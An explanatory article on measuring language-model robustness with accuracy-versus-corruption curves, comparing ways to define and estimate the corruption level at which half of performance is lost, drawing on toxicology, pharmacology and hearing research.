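# Accuracy-versus-corruption curves for language models and the corruption level at which half of performance is lost

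## What a corruption curve is and three meanings of "half of performance"

A corruption curve is a graph of a language model's accuracy against the amount of damage in its input. To draw one, researchers take questions with known answers, damage the wording in a fixed way (such as adding typing errors, deleting words or shuffling letters), and count how many the model answers correctly. They then repeat the test with heavier damage. Accuracy usually falls, and the curve shows how far and how fast. This matters in practice because much of the text that working systems receive is imperfect. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, mention scanning errors, speech-transcription errors and copy-paste noise.

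A whole curve is hard to quote, so people often reduce it to one number, the corruption level at which the model has lost half of its performance. The idea comes from toxicology. *The Error of Determination of Toxicity* (Trevan, 1927) proposed rating a poison by the dose that kills half of a large group of animals. Half of a group of animals is unambiguous, but half of a model's performance can mean three different things, and a single curve can give a noticeably different answer for each.

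### The curve and its parts

Suppose a traveller types "What time does the last train to Leeds leave on Sunday?" into a chatbot. The question has 44 letters. If the traveller hits a neighbouring key for four of them, the chatbot might receive "Whst time does tje last train to Leeds leabe on Sundsy?", which most people could still answer. With 22 such errors, the name of the city may be unrecognisable. Even a low rate of typos can make a strong model less accurate. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in its thinking mode, lost an average of 14.7 percentage points under keyboard noise at a corruption rate of 10%, from a clean score of about 91%.

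The corruption rate is the share of input units that a stated procedure damages. A unit can be a character, a word or a token (a piece of text, usually a word or part of a word, produced by the model's tokenizer). In the train question, the unit is the letter, the procedure replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, and the rate is 4 in 44, or 9%. The same four typos affect four of the eleven words, so the rate is 36% if the unit is the word. Both figures are correct, so a rate is hard to interpret without its unit and procedure.

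The corruption rate also depends on which text is counted in the denominator. Garg and Beck tested five ready-made models on science questions, reading comprehension and commonsense questions. They damaged only one region of each prompt, leaving the answer options and fixed labels such as "Question" intact, and measured the rate against that region's length in tokens. A 50% rate in their results therefore covers less than half of what the model read. At equal rates, their four procedures did very different amounts of harm. Deleting words and replacing words with function words hurt most, shuffling the letters inside words hurt less, and inserting irrelevant sentences hurt least.

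The corruption must also be label-preserving, meaning it leaves the correct answer unchanged and still recoverable from the input. Two wrong letters can turn "Sunday" into "Monday", so that the traveller's question now asks for a Monday time. A model that gives the Monday time has answered that question correctly but will be marked wrong. Without this condition, the curve mixes the model's failures with questions that nobody could get right.

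With that in place the definition is short. Let D_r be a procedure that damages a share r of the units, let x be a question, y its correct answer and f(x) the model's answer. Then

A(r) = the share of questions for which f(D_r(x)) = y.

Most procedures choose at random which units to damage, so A(r) is an average over many possible damaged versions, and any measured value carries some estimation error. The left end of the curve, A(0), is the clean accuracy, written A0 from here on. Chance accuracy, written c, is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four equally likely options, 50% with two, and close to zero when the model has to produce the answer itself. Accuracy can fall below c if the model comments on the garbling in a multiple-choice question instead of picking an option, because such replies score zero.

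*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) measured a corruption curve for Qwen3-30B, with thinking mode off, on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems with free-form numerical answers. Accuracy was 94.1% on clean text and fell to 48.2%, 29.5%, 12.2% and 1.1% at typo strengths of 30, 50, 70 and 100 on the paper's own scale.

People call such a curve graceful if accuracy falls gradually over a wide range of corruption rates, and abrupt if accuracy holds up at first and then falls mostly within a narrow range. These descriptions make sense only if the horizontal axis measures the same thing throughout. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four models at five severity levels and found that performance declined gently up to level 4 and collapsed at level 5. But level 5 contains the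 tests with impossible premises, which every model failed almost completely. Because these are a different kind of test, the drop is poor evidence that accuracy collapses once ordinary damage passes some critical amount.

### Where to put the halfway mark

The half-loss level is the corruption rate at which a model loses half of its performance, and its value depends on how "half" is defined. The simplest definition is an accuracy of 50%, whatever the model scored on clean text. Another is half of clean accuracy, A0/2. A third is the midpoint between clean accuracy and chance accuracy c, which is c + (A0 − c)/2.

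Garg and Beck use the fixed 50% mark. Besides using ready-made models, they trained a small network to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and damaged a share of the positions in each sequence. The network kept 50% accuracy up to a corruption rate of 40%. After further training on sequences with half of their positions damaged, it kept 50% accuracy up to a rate of 90%. The choice of mark hardly matters here, because half of clean accuracy, halfway to chance and plain 50% are within a fraction of a point of each other. Clean accuracy was 99.9% before the extra training and 99.7% after it, and the network chooses its answer from a vocabulary of 13,008 tokens, so a blind guess would almost never be right.

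In the same experiment, when Garg and Beck did the extra training at a corruption rate of 90%, clean accuracy itself dropped to 60.0%. For that version of the network, the fixed mark of 50% is well above half of clean accuracy, which is 30%.

The fixed 50% mark combines how well a model does on clean text with how much accuracy it loses under corruption. In the severity-ladder results, OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 98% on clean text to 65% at the top of the ladder, a loss of 33 points. Microsoft's smaller phi4-mini fell from 72% to 41%, a loss of 31 points. By the fixed mark, phi4-mini has passed its half-loss level and o4-mini hasn't, although o4-mini lost slightly more. By half of clean accuracy (49% for o4-mini and 36% for phi4-mini), neither model has fallen that far. A model that scores 48% on clean text has no half-loss level under the fixed mark, because it starts below 50%.

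Setting the mark at half of clean accuracy accounts for models' different starting accuracies but not for guessing. The mark lies above chance only if clean accuracy A0 is more than twice chance accuracy c (A0 > 2c), which means above 40% with five options and above 50% with four. If a model scores 45% on a clean four-option test, half of that is 22.5%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. The curve might therefore never reach the mark, even if corruption removed all of the model's ability. On yes/no questions, the condition would require clean accuracy above 100%. Even a perfect model would fall to the 50% mark only when it was reduced to guessing.

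Guessing also raises scores on some tasks more than others. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, GSM8K was the most fragile task and BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions, was the most robust. Some of that gap may arise because a model that guesses at random still scores around 50% on BoolQ, while random guessing doesn't help with GSM8K's word problems.

Putting the mark halfway to chance removes this difficulty, as long as clean accuracy is above chance to begin with. It amounts to asking when the ratio

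(A(r) − c) / (A0 − c)

falls to one half. The ratio is called above-chance retention, and it returns later in connection with published results. The three marks also stand in a fixed relation to each other. Halfway to chance is always higher than half of clean accuracy, by exactly c/2, so a steadily falling curve passes it sooner. The fixed 50% mark can never be lower than half of clean accuracy, because no model scores above 100%. Whether a falling curve meets 50% before or after it is halfway to chance depends on whether A0 + c is below or above 100%.

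### A constructed example

The figures below are constructed. They describe an imaginary model on an imaginary four-option test, so chance is 25%.

| Corruption rate | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 86% | 74% | 56% | 42% | 33% |

None of the halfway marks falls on a measured point, so the corruption level at each one has to be estimated. The simplest method is linear interpolation, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines.

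Accuracy falls from 56% at 30% corruption to 42% at 40% corruption, a drop of 14 points. It reaches 50% after the first 6 points of that drop, so linear interpolation puts the crossing at 30 + 10 × 6/14, or about 34.3% corruption.

Half of clean accuracy is 45%. That is 11 points down the same stretch, at 30 + 10 × 11/14, or about 37.9%.

The model starts 65 points above chance (90 − 25), so the point halfway to chance is 25 + 65/2 = 57.5% accuracy. The curve crosses this level earlier, between 20% and 30% corruption, where accuracy drops from 74% to 56%. Linear interpolation puts the crossing at 20 + 10 × (74 − 57.5)/(74 − 56), or about 29.2% corruption.

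| Halfway mark | Accuracy at the mark | Half-loss level |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 50% | 50% | 34.3% |
| Half of clean accuracy | 45% | 37.9% |
| Halfway from clean accuracy to chance | 57.5% | 29.2% |

These thresholds span nearly nine percentage points, even though they all come from the same six numbers. If one paper reported 29% for this model and another reported 38% for a rival with an identical curve, a reader would naturally think the rival was more robust. At a corruption rate of 37.9%, the model has lost half of its clean accuracy but retains only 20/65, or 31%, of its above-chance accuracy.

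The spread between the definitions comes mostly from the answer format. If the same six accuracies came from a test with open answers, where c is about zero, halfway to chance would be 45%, the same as half of clean accuracy. The GSM8K curve quoted earlier comes from an open-answer test. By interpolation, it crosses 50% at a typo strength of about 29 and loses half of clean accuracy at about 31, so the choice of definition makes little difference. Other factors change the half-loss level much more. When the same researchers put a passage of useless background before each problem, accuracy at strength 30 was 58.2% instead of 48.2%, and by the same interpolation the model lost half of its clean accuracy at about 43. A half-loss level is specific to a combination of model, task, corruption type and prompt layout.

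### In what sense the number is a median

Before 1927 toxicologists usually quoted a "minimal lethal dose". Trevan objected that some authors used the term for the dose that kills an occasional animal, others for the dose that kills half, and others for the dose that kills all of them. The highest of these doses was nearly four times the lowest for cocaine in mice, and about twenty times the lowest for dysentery toxin. Trevan instead considered each animal's individual lethal dose, the amount just sufficient to kill it. A given dose kills every animal whose individual lethal dose is that amount or less, so the mortality curve is the cumulative distribution of individual lethal doses. He proposed quoting the median of this distribution, the dose that kills half the animals, and called it the LD50. For cocaine it was about 0.49 milligrams per 20 grams of mouse.

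The translation to language models is direct. Questions stand in for animals, corruption for poison and a wrong answer for death. Suppose each question that the model gets right on clean text has its own breaking level, a corruption rate at which the answer turns wrong and beyond which it never comes right again. Let F(r) be the share of those questions whose breaking level is r or lower. With no guessing,

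A(r) = A0 × (1 − F(r)),

and accuracy reaches half of A0 exactly when F(r) reaches one half. The half-loss level, by the half-of-clean mark, is then the median breaking level.

The constructed curve illustrates the median breaking level, if one ignores guessing. Out of 100 questions, the model initially gets 90 right. Of these, 4 break by a corruption rate of 10%, another 12 by 20%, 18 more by 30%, 14 more by 40% and 9 more by 50%. The 45th breaks between 30% and 40%, at an interpolated rate of 37.9%. The remaining 33 questions survive the highest rate tested, so their breaking levels are unknown. Calculating the mean would require those levels, but finding the median doesn't. Trevan preferred the median for a similar reason. He thought the arithmetic mean was better in theory, but the median requires testing only near the middle.

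The curve falls more steeply when the questions break at similar levels of corruption, and more gradually when their breaking levels are far apart. Trevan noted the same pattern in his animals, whose curve came closer to a vertical line the less their individual lethal doses varied. The median alone does not show how widely the breaking levels vary.

Guessing spoils the simple reading in two ways. Some of the 90 right answers were luck, and some questions that break will still come out right by luck. Suppose the model can really solve a share k of the questions and picks blindly among the four options on the rest. Then A0 = k + (1 − k)c, which gives k = (A0 − c)/(1 − c). For the constructed model that is 65/75, so it solves about 87 questions and gets lucky on about 3. As questions break they join the pool of guesses, and the curve becomes

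A(r) = c + (A0 − c) × (1 − F(r)),

where F now counts only questions that the model could solve. This reaches F = 1/2 at the point halfway to chance. So with guessing in play the median breaking level is 29.2%, and the half-of-clean figure of 37.9% marks the rate by which 69% of the solvable questions have broken.

Toxicologists had already met the same problem, because some animals die during an experiment from causes other than the poison. Finney's standard handbook, *Probit Analysis* (1952), gives the example of a plant insecticide tested on grain beetles. The lowest dose of one root affected 46.0% of the beetles, but 21 of the 129 beetles that got no poison (16.3%) were affected too. Finney uses 17.0% as his working estimate of the natural rate, so the effect due to the poison is (0.460 − 0.170)/(1 − 0.170), or 34.9%. This formula has the same form as the expression for k, with natural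 mortality in place of chance. It also relies on a similar assumption, that the background rate is known and applies evenly. That assumption fails for a model that can rule out two of the four options, or that picks option A whenever it is stuck, because it isn't guessing at 25% on every question.

Correct answers that return at higher corruption are a more serious problem for the median reading. A model may get a question wrong at 30% corruption and right again at 40%, perhaps because the heavier corruption happened to spare the one word that mattered. That question then has no single breaking level. Trevan suspected something similar in animals, whose individual lethal doses probably vary from day to day. He could not observe this because an animal dies only once, but a model can be given the same question many times.

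The curve doesn't show whether corruption makes some questions fail every time or all questions fail some of the time. Suppose a model answers 100 open-ended questions correctly on clean text, and its accuracy falls to 50% at some corruption rate. At one extreme, it might fail 50 of the questions on every try and still answer the other 50 correctly every time. That rate would then separate fragile questions from sturdy ones, as an LD50 separates mice that die from mice that survive. At the other extreme, the model might answer each of the 100 questions correctly on half of the tries, depending on which letters are corrupted.

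### Shares and sizes

Pharmacology has two measures similar to the LD50. The half-maximal effective concentration (EC50) is the drug concentration that produces a response halfway between the baseline and the maximum. The half-maximal inhibitory concentration (IC50) is the concentration that cuts a biological process, such as enzyme activity, by half. The halfway-to-chance mark is defined much like the EC50, with chance accuracy as the baseline.

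But these two measures often describe the size of a response, whereas the LD50 always describes the share of a population that responds. Finney gives examples of both. Insulin lowers a rabbit's blood sugar, and one can ask what dose produces half of the greatest possible fall. This is a graded response, so the question makes sense for a single rabbit. Death is not graded, so the "50%" in LD50 can only refer to a group. *What does LD50 mean?*, a plain-language guide from Canada's occupational health centre, calls this kind of test "quantal", because the effect either occurs or does not. It adds that using death as the end point allows comparisons between chemicals that poison the body in very different ways. Counting wrong answers similarly allows comparisons between typos, deletions and shuffled words.

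Accuracy is quantal, meaning that each answer is either right or wrong, so a fall from 90% to 45% means that the model answers half as many questions correctly. Some scores for language models are graded instead, such as F1, which gives partial credit based on how many words the model's answer shares with the reference answer. If average F1 falls by half, half of the answers may have lost all their credit, or every answer may have lost about half of its credit. In the second case, there may be no median question. In some of their analyses, Garg and Beck make the graded score quantal by counting an answer as correct when its F1 is at least 0.5. This restores the count of questions but adds another cut-off that can shift the half-loss level.

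## Measuring a curve and estimating where half is lost

The worked example treated its six accuracies as exact. In practice, every point on a corruption curve is an estimate from a limited set of questions, and the procedure could have corrupted each question in many other ways. Two teams testing the same model can therefore report different half-loss levels, partly because of test choices they could have settled beforehand.

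### Running the test

The researcher first describes the unit and the procedure precisely enough for someone else to repeat the corruption. For example, "Replace 10% of the letters with neighbouring keys" doesn't specify what happens to digits, and changing a digit in an arithmetic problem changes the answer. Rounding can also make the actual rate differ from the intended one. If the intended rate is 10%, a seven-word question that loses one word has lost 14% of its words. It is safer to record the rate each question actually received and plot the average.

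Corruption should leave the instructions and answer options intact, as it did in Garg and Beck's experiments. If there are typos in the line that asks for a single letter, the model may give the right answer in the wrong form, and typos in the options may make two of them look alike. Accuracy then falls for reasons that have little to do with reading the question.

A small pilot run shows roughly where accuracy drops, and the corruption rates for the main test should lie on both sides of that drop. The test should use the same questions at every rate. Suppose accuracy falls from 74% at a corruption rate of 20% to 56% at a rate of 30%, with 200 questions at each. The 18-point drop has a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 4.7 points if the two rates use different questions, because one set may be harder. Using the same questions reduces the standard error to about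 2.7 points, provided that no question answered incorrectly at 20% is answered correctly at 30%.

The researcher can also nest the damage, so that each heavier version of a question contains every typo in the lighter ones. To do this, the researcher puts the question's letters in a random order and decides in advance which wrong letter would replace each one. The 10% version replaces the first tenth of the letters in that order, and the 20% version replaces the first fifth. A heavier version then can't leave intact a crucial word that a lighter one damaged, which removes one reason a model might fail a question at low corruption but answer it correctly at higher corruption. This can still happen by luck. Nesting suits typos and deletions better than shuffled words, because moving one more word also shifts the words that had already moved.

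A single random order may hit or miss the important words by chance, so the test needs several orders, each from a different random seed (the number that starts the computer's random generator). Adding seeds is not equivalent to adding questions. Similarly, *Assay Operations for SAR Support*, a chapter on drug screening in the Assay Guidance Manual, published by the US National Institutes of Health, warns that repeated measurements within a run are often correlated and therefore recommends averaging them into one point per concentration.

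The extra seeds reduce the standard error more when the model gets the same question right with some seeds and wrong with others. With 200 questions, an accuracy of 57.5% and one seed, the standard error is about 3.5 points. If the model gets each question either always right or always wrong at that corruption rate, five seeds leave the error at 3.5 points. If it has a 57.5% chance of getting any question right on each try, five seeds reduce the error to about 1.6 points. Comparing each question's results across seeds shows which case is closer to the data.

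The researcher also needs to decide how to score malformed answers before seeing any results. If a fifth of replies under heavy corruption are malformed and the rest are blind guesses among four options, counting the malformed ones as wrong makes accuracy level off at 20% instead of 25%. Leaving them out raises measured accuracy at the corruption rates where the model struggles most. Either rule is defensible, but choosing between them after seeing the results lets the researcher move the half-loss level.

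### Three ways to find the crossing

Linear interpolation uses only the measured points on either side of the halfway mark, so it needs no theory about the shape of the whole curve. But it can give more than one answer when measured accuracy goes back up. A second model might match the one in the worked example up to a corruption rate of 30%, then score 59% at 40% and 33% at 50%. Its mark for halfway to chance is also 57.5%. The rise from 56% to 59% could easily be sampling error, but it makes the interpolated curve cross the mark three times, at 29.2%, 35.0% and 40.6%.

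Monotone regression assumes that true accuracy never rises with corruption, and fits the closest curve to the measurements that never rises. Oron and Flournoy (2017), in *Centered Isotonic Regression*, describe the usual algorithm for rising dose-response curves, and the same steps work for falling ones. For a falling curve, the algorithm moves through the corruption levels until it finds a rise in accuracy from one level to the next. It replaces both values with their average, weighted by the number of observations, and continues pooling neighbours until no rises remain.

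For the second model, the algorithm replaces 56% and 59% with 57.5% at both levels. This is exactly the halfway mark, so every corruption rate from 30% to 40% counts as the half-loss level. Oron and Flournoy's centred version avoids this by placing a single point in the middle of the flat stretch, here at 35%, and interpolating from there. In their simulations, when values were out of order, the centred version had substantially smaller errors under most realistic conditions. When all values are in order, neither version changes the data, and both give the same result as plain interpolation.

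The third option is to fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped formula, to all the levels at once. One common choice is the Weibull function, which for a falling curve is

S(r) = exp(−(r/a)^b).

S falls from 1 on clean text towards 0 under heavy corruption. The parameter a sets where on the corruption axis S falls, and b sets how abruptly. With a = 35, b = 2.2, and S scaled to run from 90% to 25%, the formula comes within one percentage point of all six accuracies in the first example.

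| Method | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear interpolation | 29.2% | 29.2%, 35.0% or 40.6% |
| Monotone regression | 29.2% | anywhere from 30% to 40% |
| Centred monotone regression | 29.2% | 35.0% |
| Fitted Weibull curve | 29.6% | about 33% |

The sigmoid also gives a single answer for the second model, but it misses the measured 59% by about ten points. With 200 questions, that is roughly three standard errors, so the formula probably has the wrong shape for this model. A reader could not detect this poor fit from the 33% figure alone. With five or six corruption rates, centred monotone regression is a reasonable default, and a fitted sigmoid is a useful check on it.

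### Guess rate and lapse rate

Researchers who study perception fit curves of this kind to human observers, who sometimes guess correctly when they saw nothing and sometimes blink at the wrong moment. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I* (2001), write the probability of a correct response to a stimulus of strength x as

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × F(x).

This is the psychometric function. F is a sigmoid that rises from 0 to 1, γ is the guess rate, and λ is the lapse rate, the rate of errors that happen however strong the stimulus is. Corruption weakens the signal instead of strengthening it, so the version for a language model uses the falling curve S:

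A(r) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × S(r).

Here γ is the accuracy that remains when the damaged text no longer helps. It can be above chance because a model may be able to rule out some of the intact options without the question. Deleting the question and rerunning the test gives a direct estimate of γ.

The lapse rate λ becomes the share of questions the model gets wrong on clean text, so 1 − λ is clean accuracy. In the first example, λ is 10%. If γ equals chance accuracy, S(r) is above-chance retention. The parameters inside S, such as a and b in the Weibull formula, set where accuracy falls and how steeply.

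The word "lapse" fits people better than models. Wichmann and Hill cap the lapse rate λ at 0.06, and suggest that an observer with a higher rate needs "extra encouragement, or possibly replacement". A model's errors on clean text may come from questions that are too hard for it, so its error rate need not stay below 6%.

Fixing λ at zero can badly distort the fit. In one of Wichmann and Hill's examples, an observer completes six blocks of 50 trials in a visual detection task. In the last block, which uses the strongest stimulus, the observer answers correctly until the final trial, then blinks and guesses wrong. That one error reduces the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560 if λ is fixed at zero, but the slope is 1.062 if λ is free to vary. A curve that must reach 100% gives an error at a strong stimulus almost no probability, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to make the error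 more probable.

In their simulations, fixing λ at zero caused the fits to underestimate the slope by up to 30%. Collecting more data did not reduce the bias and only narrowed the confidence intervals around the wrong value. For a language model, the equivalent mistake is to force the curve to start at 100%. In the first example, this would raise the halfway mark from 57.5% to 62.5% and lower the interpolated half-loss level from 29.2% to 26.4%. Measuring clean accuracy directly avoids the problem.

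### Where to place the levels

Pharmacologists distinguish two kinds of half-maximal concentration. Sebaugh (2011), in *Guidelines for accurate EC50/IC50 estimation*, defines the relative kind as the concentration that gives a response midway between the two plateaus of a fitted curve. The absolute kind is the concentration that gives a response midway between the 0% and 100% controls, which are measured separately. According to the Assay Guidance Manual, people usually call both "the IC50" without stating which they mean.

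For a corruption curve, a researcher can also use either a relative midpoint, halfway between the fitted ceiling and floor, or an absolute one, halfway between measured clean accuracy and known chance accuracy. Sebaugh recommends the absolute midpoint only when the controls are stable and the error in their midpoint is below 5%. With 200 questions, a clean accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the midpoint is uncertain by about 1 point. That favours the absolute midpoint, as long as the floor is at chance.

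Under Sebaugh's guidelines, an absolute estimate also needs at least two concentrations with a predicted response above 50% and at least two below it. A relative estimate needs at least two concentrations beyond each bend, where the steep part of the curve turns into a plateau. The first example meets the absolute rule, with three corruption rates on each side of the halfway mark, but not the relative rule, because accuracy is still falling at a corruption rate of 50%, where the model scores 33%.

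If the data don't show a plateau, the Assay Guidance Manual advises fixing it at its theoretical value when this clearly improves the fit. Fixing an unobserved floor can substantially change the estimated halfway point. In one of the manual's examples, fixing the bottom of the curve reduced the fitting error from 80% to 21% and more than doubled the IC50.

Putting every level close to the expected threshold is inefficient when fitting a sigmoid. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function II*, simulated seven arrangements of six stimulus levels. The two arrangements without a level near the ceiling performed far worse than the others. Moving one level from 75% to 95% correct improved all twelve measures of precision they compared. The fit uses the whole curve to locate the threshold, so it needs data on where the curve starts. In a corruption test, the clean questions provide that data.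 Interpolation relies mainly on the levels nearest the half-loss point, so it gains more from extra levels there.

The same simulations compared four common sigmoid formulas whose curves looked almost identical. The choice of formula barely affected the width of the confidence interval at the midpoint, but it could change the width by nearly a factor of two at the point where the sigmoid had risen a fifth of the way. The midpoint is therefore a comparatively safe point to report from a fitted curve.

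### How large the error is

Let m be the halfway mark and r* the true half-loss level. Close to r*, the curve is roughly a straight line:

A(r) ≈ m − s × (r − r*),

where s is the number of accuracy points lost per point of corruption. If sampling error makes the measured accuracy too high by e, the measured curve reaches m where s × (r − r*) = e. The threshold is then off by e/s, which gives the rule

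standard error of the threshold ≈ standard error of accuracy / s.

In the first example, the mark is 57.5%. With 200 questions, the standard error of accuracy at that mark is the square root of 0.575 × 0.425/200, or about 3.5 points. The curve falls 18 points between corruption rates of 20% and 30%, so s is 1.8 and the threshold has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The estimated threshold of 29.2% therefore has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 25% to 33%. Halving the width of that interval would require 800 questions. If the curve lost only 0.5 points of accuracy per point of corruption, the threshold's standard error with 200 questions would be 7 points.

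This calculation treats clean accuracy as known. In fact it has a standard error of 2.1 points, and the halfway mark moves by half of any error in it. If clean and corrupted accuracy came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the threshold would rise to about 2.0 points. But they come from the same questions. A sample with many easy questions raises the mark and the curve together, so part of the error cancels. The relevant variance is

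Var(A(r) − A0/2) = Var(A(r)) + Var(A0)/4 − Cov(A(r), A0).

If every question the model gets right on corrupted text is also one it gets right on clean text, the standard error falls to about 1.8 points.

A bootstrap accounts for these links without requiring a formula for each case. The 200 questions stand in for the population of possible questions, and the researcher draws 200 from them at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a question is drawn, its results at every corruption rate and with every seed are included. The researcher then recalculates clean accuracy, the halfway mark and the crossing, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting thresholds form the interval.

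Wichmann and Hill's bootstrap generates new responses separately at each corruption level, which suits experiments with separate trials at each level. If every level uses the same questions, separate draws can combine an easy sample on clean text with a hard sample at 30% corruption, which could never happen in the real test. The resulting interval may be too wide, as in the calculation above, or too narrow. It would be too narrow, for example, if a fixed 50% mark fell midway between two tested levels, each with an error of 3.5 points, and the same questions failed at both. Separate draws would treat the errors as independent, so they would partly cancel and leave about 2.5 points, when the actual error would stay near 3.5. To compare two models, the researcher should use the same drawn questions for both and calculate the difference between their thresholds.

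Bootstrap intervals for these estimators can be unreliable. *Simulation study of characteristics of statistical estimators of inhibition concentration* examined toxicity tests and found that bootstrap intervals for an interpolation method missed the true value more often than they should, while intervals from a fitted model mostly achieved their stated coverage. Oron and Flournoy report similar doubts about bootstrap intervals for monotone regression and use direct formulas instead, but those formulas assume independent responses, and responses to shared questions aren't independent. An interval method can be checked by simulating results from a curve with a known half-loss level, preserving the correlation between rates, and counting how often the interval contains that level.

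### Curves that never reach the mark

If accuracy is still above the halfway mark at the highest corruption rate tested, the half-loss level is a censored threshold, meaning it is known only to be higher than that rate. The Assay Guidance Manual recommends reporting this as greater than the highest concentration tested, or as less than the lowest if the curve has already passed the mark there. If the highest rate tested is 50% and a model is still above the mark, its half-loss level would be reported as ">50%".

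Some researchers substitute a number for censored results so they can include them in later calculations. *Gene-signature-derived IC50s/EC50s reflect the potency of causative upstream targets and downstream phenotypes* assigned some inactive compounds a value ten times the highest concentration tested. For a corruption test that stopped at 50%, this would give an impossible rate of 500%. Using the highest tested rate instead makes the sturdiest models look weaker than they are.

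*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows how this substitution can affect an average. The study adds random noise to a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The input text stays undamaged, so this is not a corruption curve in the sense used here, but the estimation problem is the same. At each layer of the model, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) classifies sentences as morally loaded or neutral. A layer's "critical noise" is the lowest tested noise level at which the probe's accuracy falls below 60%, compared with 50% for chance.

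The original noise levels were 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. A layer that never fell below 60% was given a value of 10, which was then averaged with the other layers' values as if it were a measurement. Reblitz-Richardson pointed out that this hides any tolerance above 10, and extended the range to 100. With the wider range, the average critical noise at one stage in the training of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, was 18.3, whereas the original range would have limited it to 10 at most.

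Critical noise is also distorted at the low end. A probe whose accuracy is below 60% before any noise is added automatically gets a critical noise of 0.1, and many probes are in this position early in training. As they pass 60%, average critical noise rises, but part of the rise reflects better accuracy on clean activations rather than greater tolerance of noise. Corruption curves would have the same problem if models that start below the fixed 50% mark received a half-loss level of zero, so a table should mark those levels as undefined.

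Wide gaps between noise levels also add error. A layer that fails at a noise level of 3.1 receives a value of 10, because no level between 3 and 10 was tested. Reblitz-Richardson compared three versions of the model, further trained on fables, on blunt moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on a text by Darwin. Their average critical noise was 7.38, 5.63 and 6.94 respectively, so the version trained on moral statements seemed the most fragile.

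That version also had slightly smaller activations, which makes the same noise relatively larger. Correcting for this on the original levels reversed the ordering, and Reblitz-Richardson traced the reversal to censoring. For example, dividing a capped value of 10 by a smaller activation size gives a larger result even though the true value is unknown, which can reverse the ordering. Recalculating without fixed levels or a cap restored the original ordering. After the correction for activation size, the fable and moral-statement versions differed by 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.91, so the evidence for a difference is weak.

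When some models don't reach half loss within the tested range, the median threshold is often a better summary than a mean that substitutes values for the missing thresholds. Suppose five models have half-loss levels of 20%, 25%, 35%, >50% and >50%. The median is 35% whatever the last two values are, whereas the mean is unknown. Bootstrap samples in which the curve never reaches half loss should likewise stay in the ranking as ">50%", because discarding them would remove the highest thresholds. If more than 2.5% of the samples are ">50%", the upper limit of the 95% interval is also ">50%".

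## The case for a single half-loss threshold

A half-loss level leaves out most of the curve and takes some care to estimate. Researchers in several fields still report such a number because comparing accuracies directly also has problems.

The accuracy gap between two models depends on how heavily the researcher damages the text. Suppose a sturdier model has the same curve as the imaginary model in the worked example, but shifted ten percentage points to the right, so that it still scores 90% at 10% corruption. The sturdier model leads by 4 points at 10% corruption, 18 points at 30% and 9 points at 50%. A researcher who tested at only one rate could report any of these gaps. The two models' accuracy falls halfway to chance at corruption rates of 29.2% and 39.2%, and the ten-point difference between these half-loss levels equals the full shift between the curves.

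The difference between the two models' half-loss thresholds is also measured in units of corruption. If corruption is measured per letter, the more robust model can take about ten more typos per hundred letters before it loses half of its above-chance accuracy. This is easier to compare with the error rate of a scanner or a careless typist than a gap in accuracy points is.

The halfway mark usually falls on a steep part of the curve, where an error in measured accuracy causes only a small error in the threshold. With 200 questions, the first model's half-loss level has a standard error of about 2 points. The corruption rate at which the model falls to 88%, on the flatter stretch near clean text, would have a standard error of almost 6 points. Models are also harder to tell apart at the flat ends of the curve. Several good models may score above 95% on nearly clean text and near chance under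 very heavy corruption.

Thresholds also make large sets of results easier to compare. Garg and Beck's tests cover five models, three tasks and four kinds of damage, which makes 60 curves. Few readers will compare that many by eye, but they can scan a table of 60 thresholds.

### The speech reception threshold

Hearing researchers face a similar problem when they measure how well people follow speech in noise. They usually summarize the results with the speech reception threshold, which Hu, Swanson and Heller (2015) define in *A Statistical Method for the Analysis of Speech Intelligibility Tests* as the signal-to-noise ratio at which a listener scores 50% correct. This ratio compares the levels of the speech and the background noise in decibels (dB). It is zero when the two are equal and negative when the noise is louder, so a lower threshold means better hearing.

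Listeners differ so much that at any one noise level, some may understand nearly everything and others nearly nothing. Hu and colleagues give this as a reason to measure a threshold for each person. The test adjusts the noise as it goes along. *Speech Reception Threshold Estimation via EEG‐Based Continuous Speech Envelope Reconstruction* describes a Danish version with five-word sentences, in which the noise changes after each sentence by

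g × (share of words repeated correctly − 0.5).

The constant g is 8 dB for the first four sentences and 4 dB after that. In the later stage, a listener who repeats all five words hears the next sentence with 2 dB more noise, and one who repeats none hears it with 2 dB less. The noise settles near the level at which the listener repeats half of the words correctly, and the threshold is the average signal-to-noise ratio from the fifth sentence to the fortieth. A researcher could test a language model similarly, by raising the corruption rate after a right answer and lowering it after a wrong one. The researcher would then ask most questions near the 50% mark and learn little about the rest of the curve.

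A steep curve can make the threshold precise. *Development and evaluation of the Digit Triplet Test in Swahili language* describes a test in which listeners repeat groups of three digits. When each digit was scored separately, the share correct rose by about 20 percentage points per decibel. The threshold averaged −10.3 dB and varied by only about 0.2 dB across the four test lists.

But the steepest part of a curve may still be shallow. MacPherson and Akeroyd (2014), in *Variations in the slope of the psychometric functions for speech intelligibility*, collected 885 curves from 139 studies and found slopes from 1 to 44 points per decibel, with a median of 6.6. An error of 5 points in a listener's score would move the threshold by about 0.1 dB on the steepest curve, 0.8 dB at the median slope and 5 dB on the shallowest. Even so, they note that studies have often concentrated on the threshold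 and far less often considered the slope.

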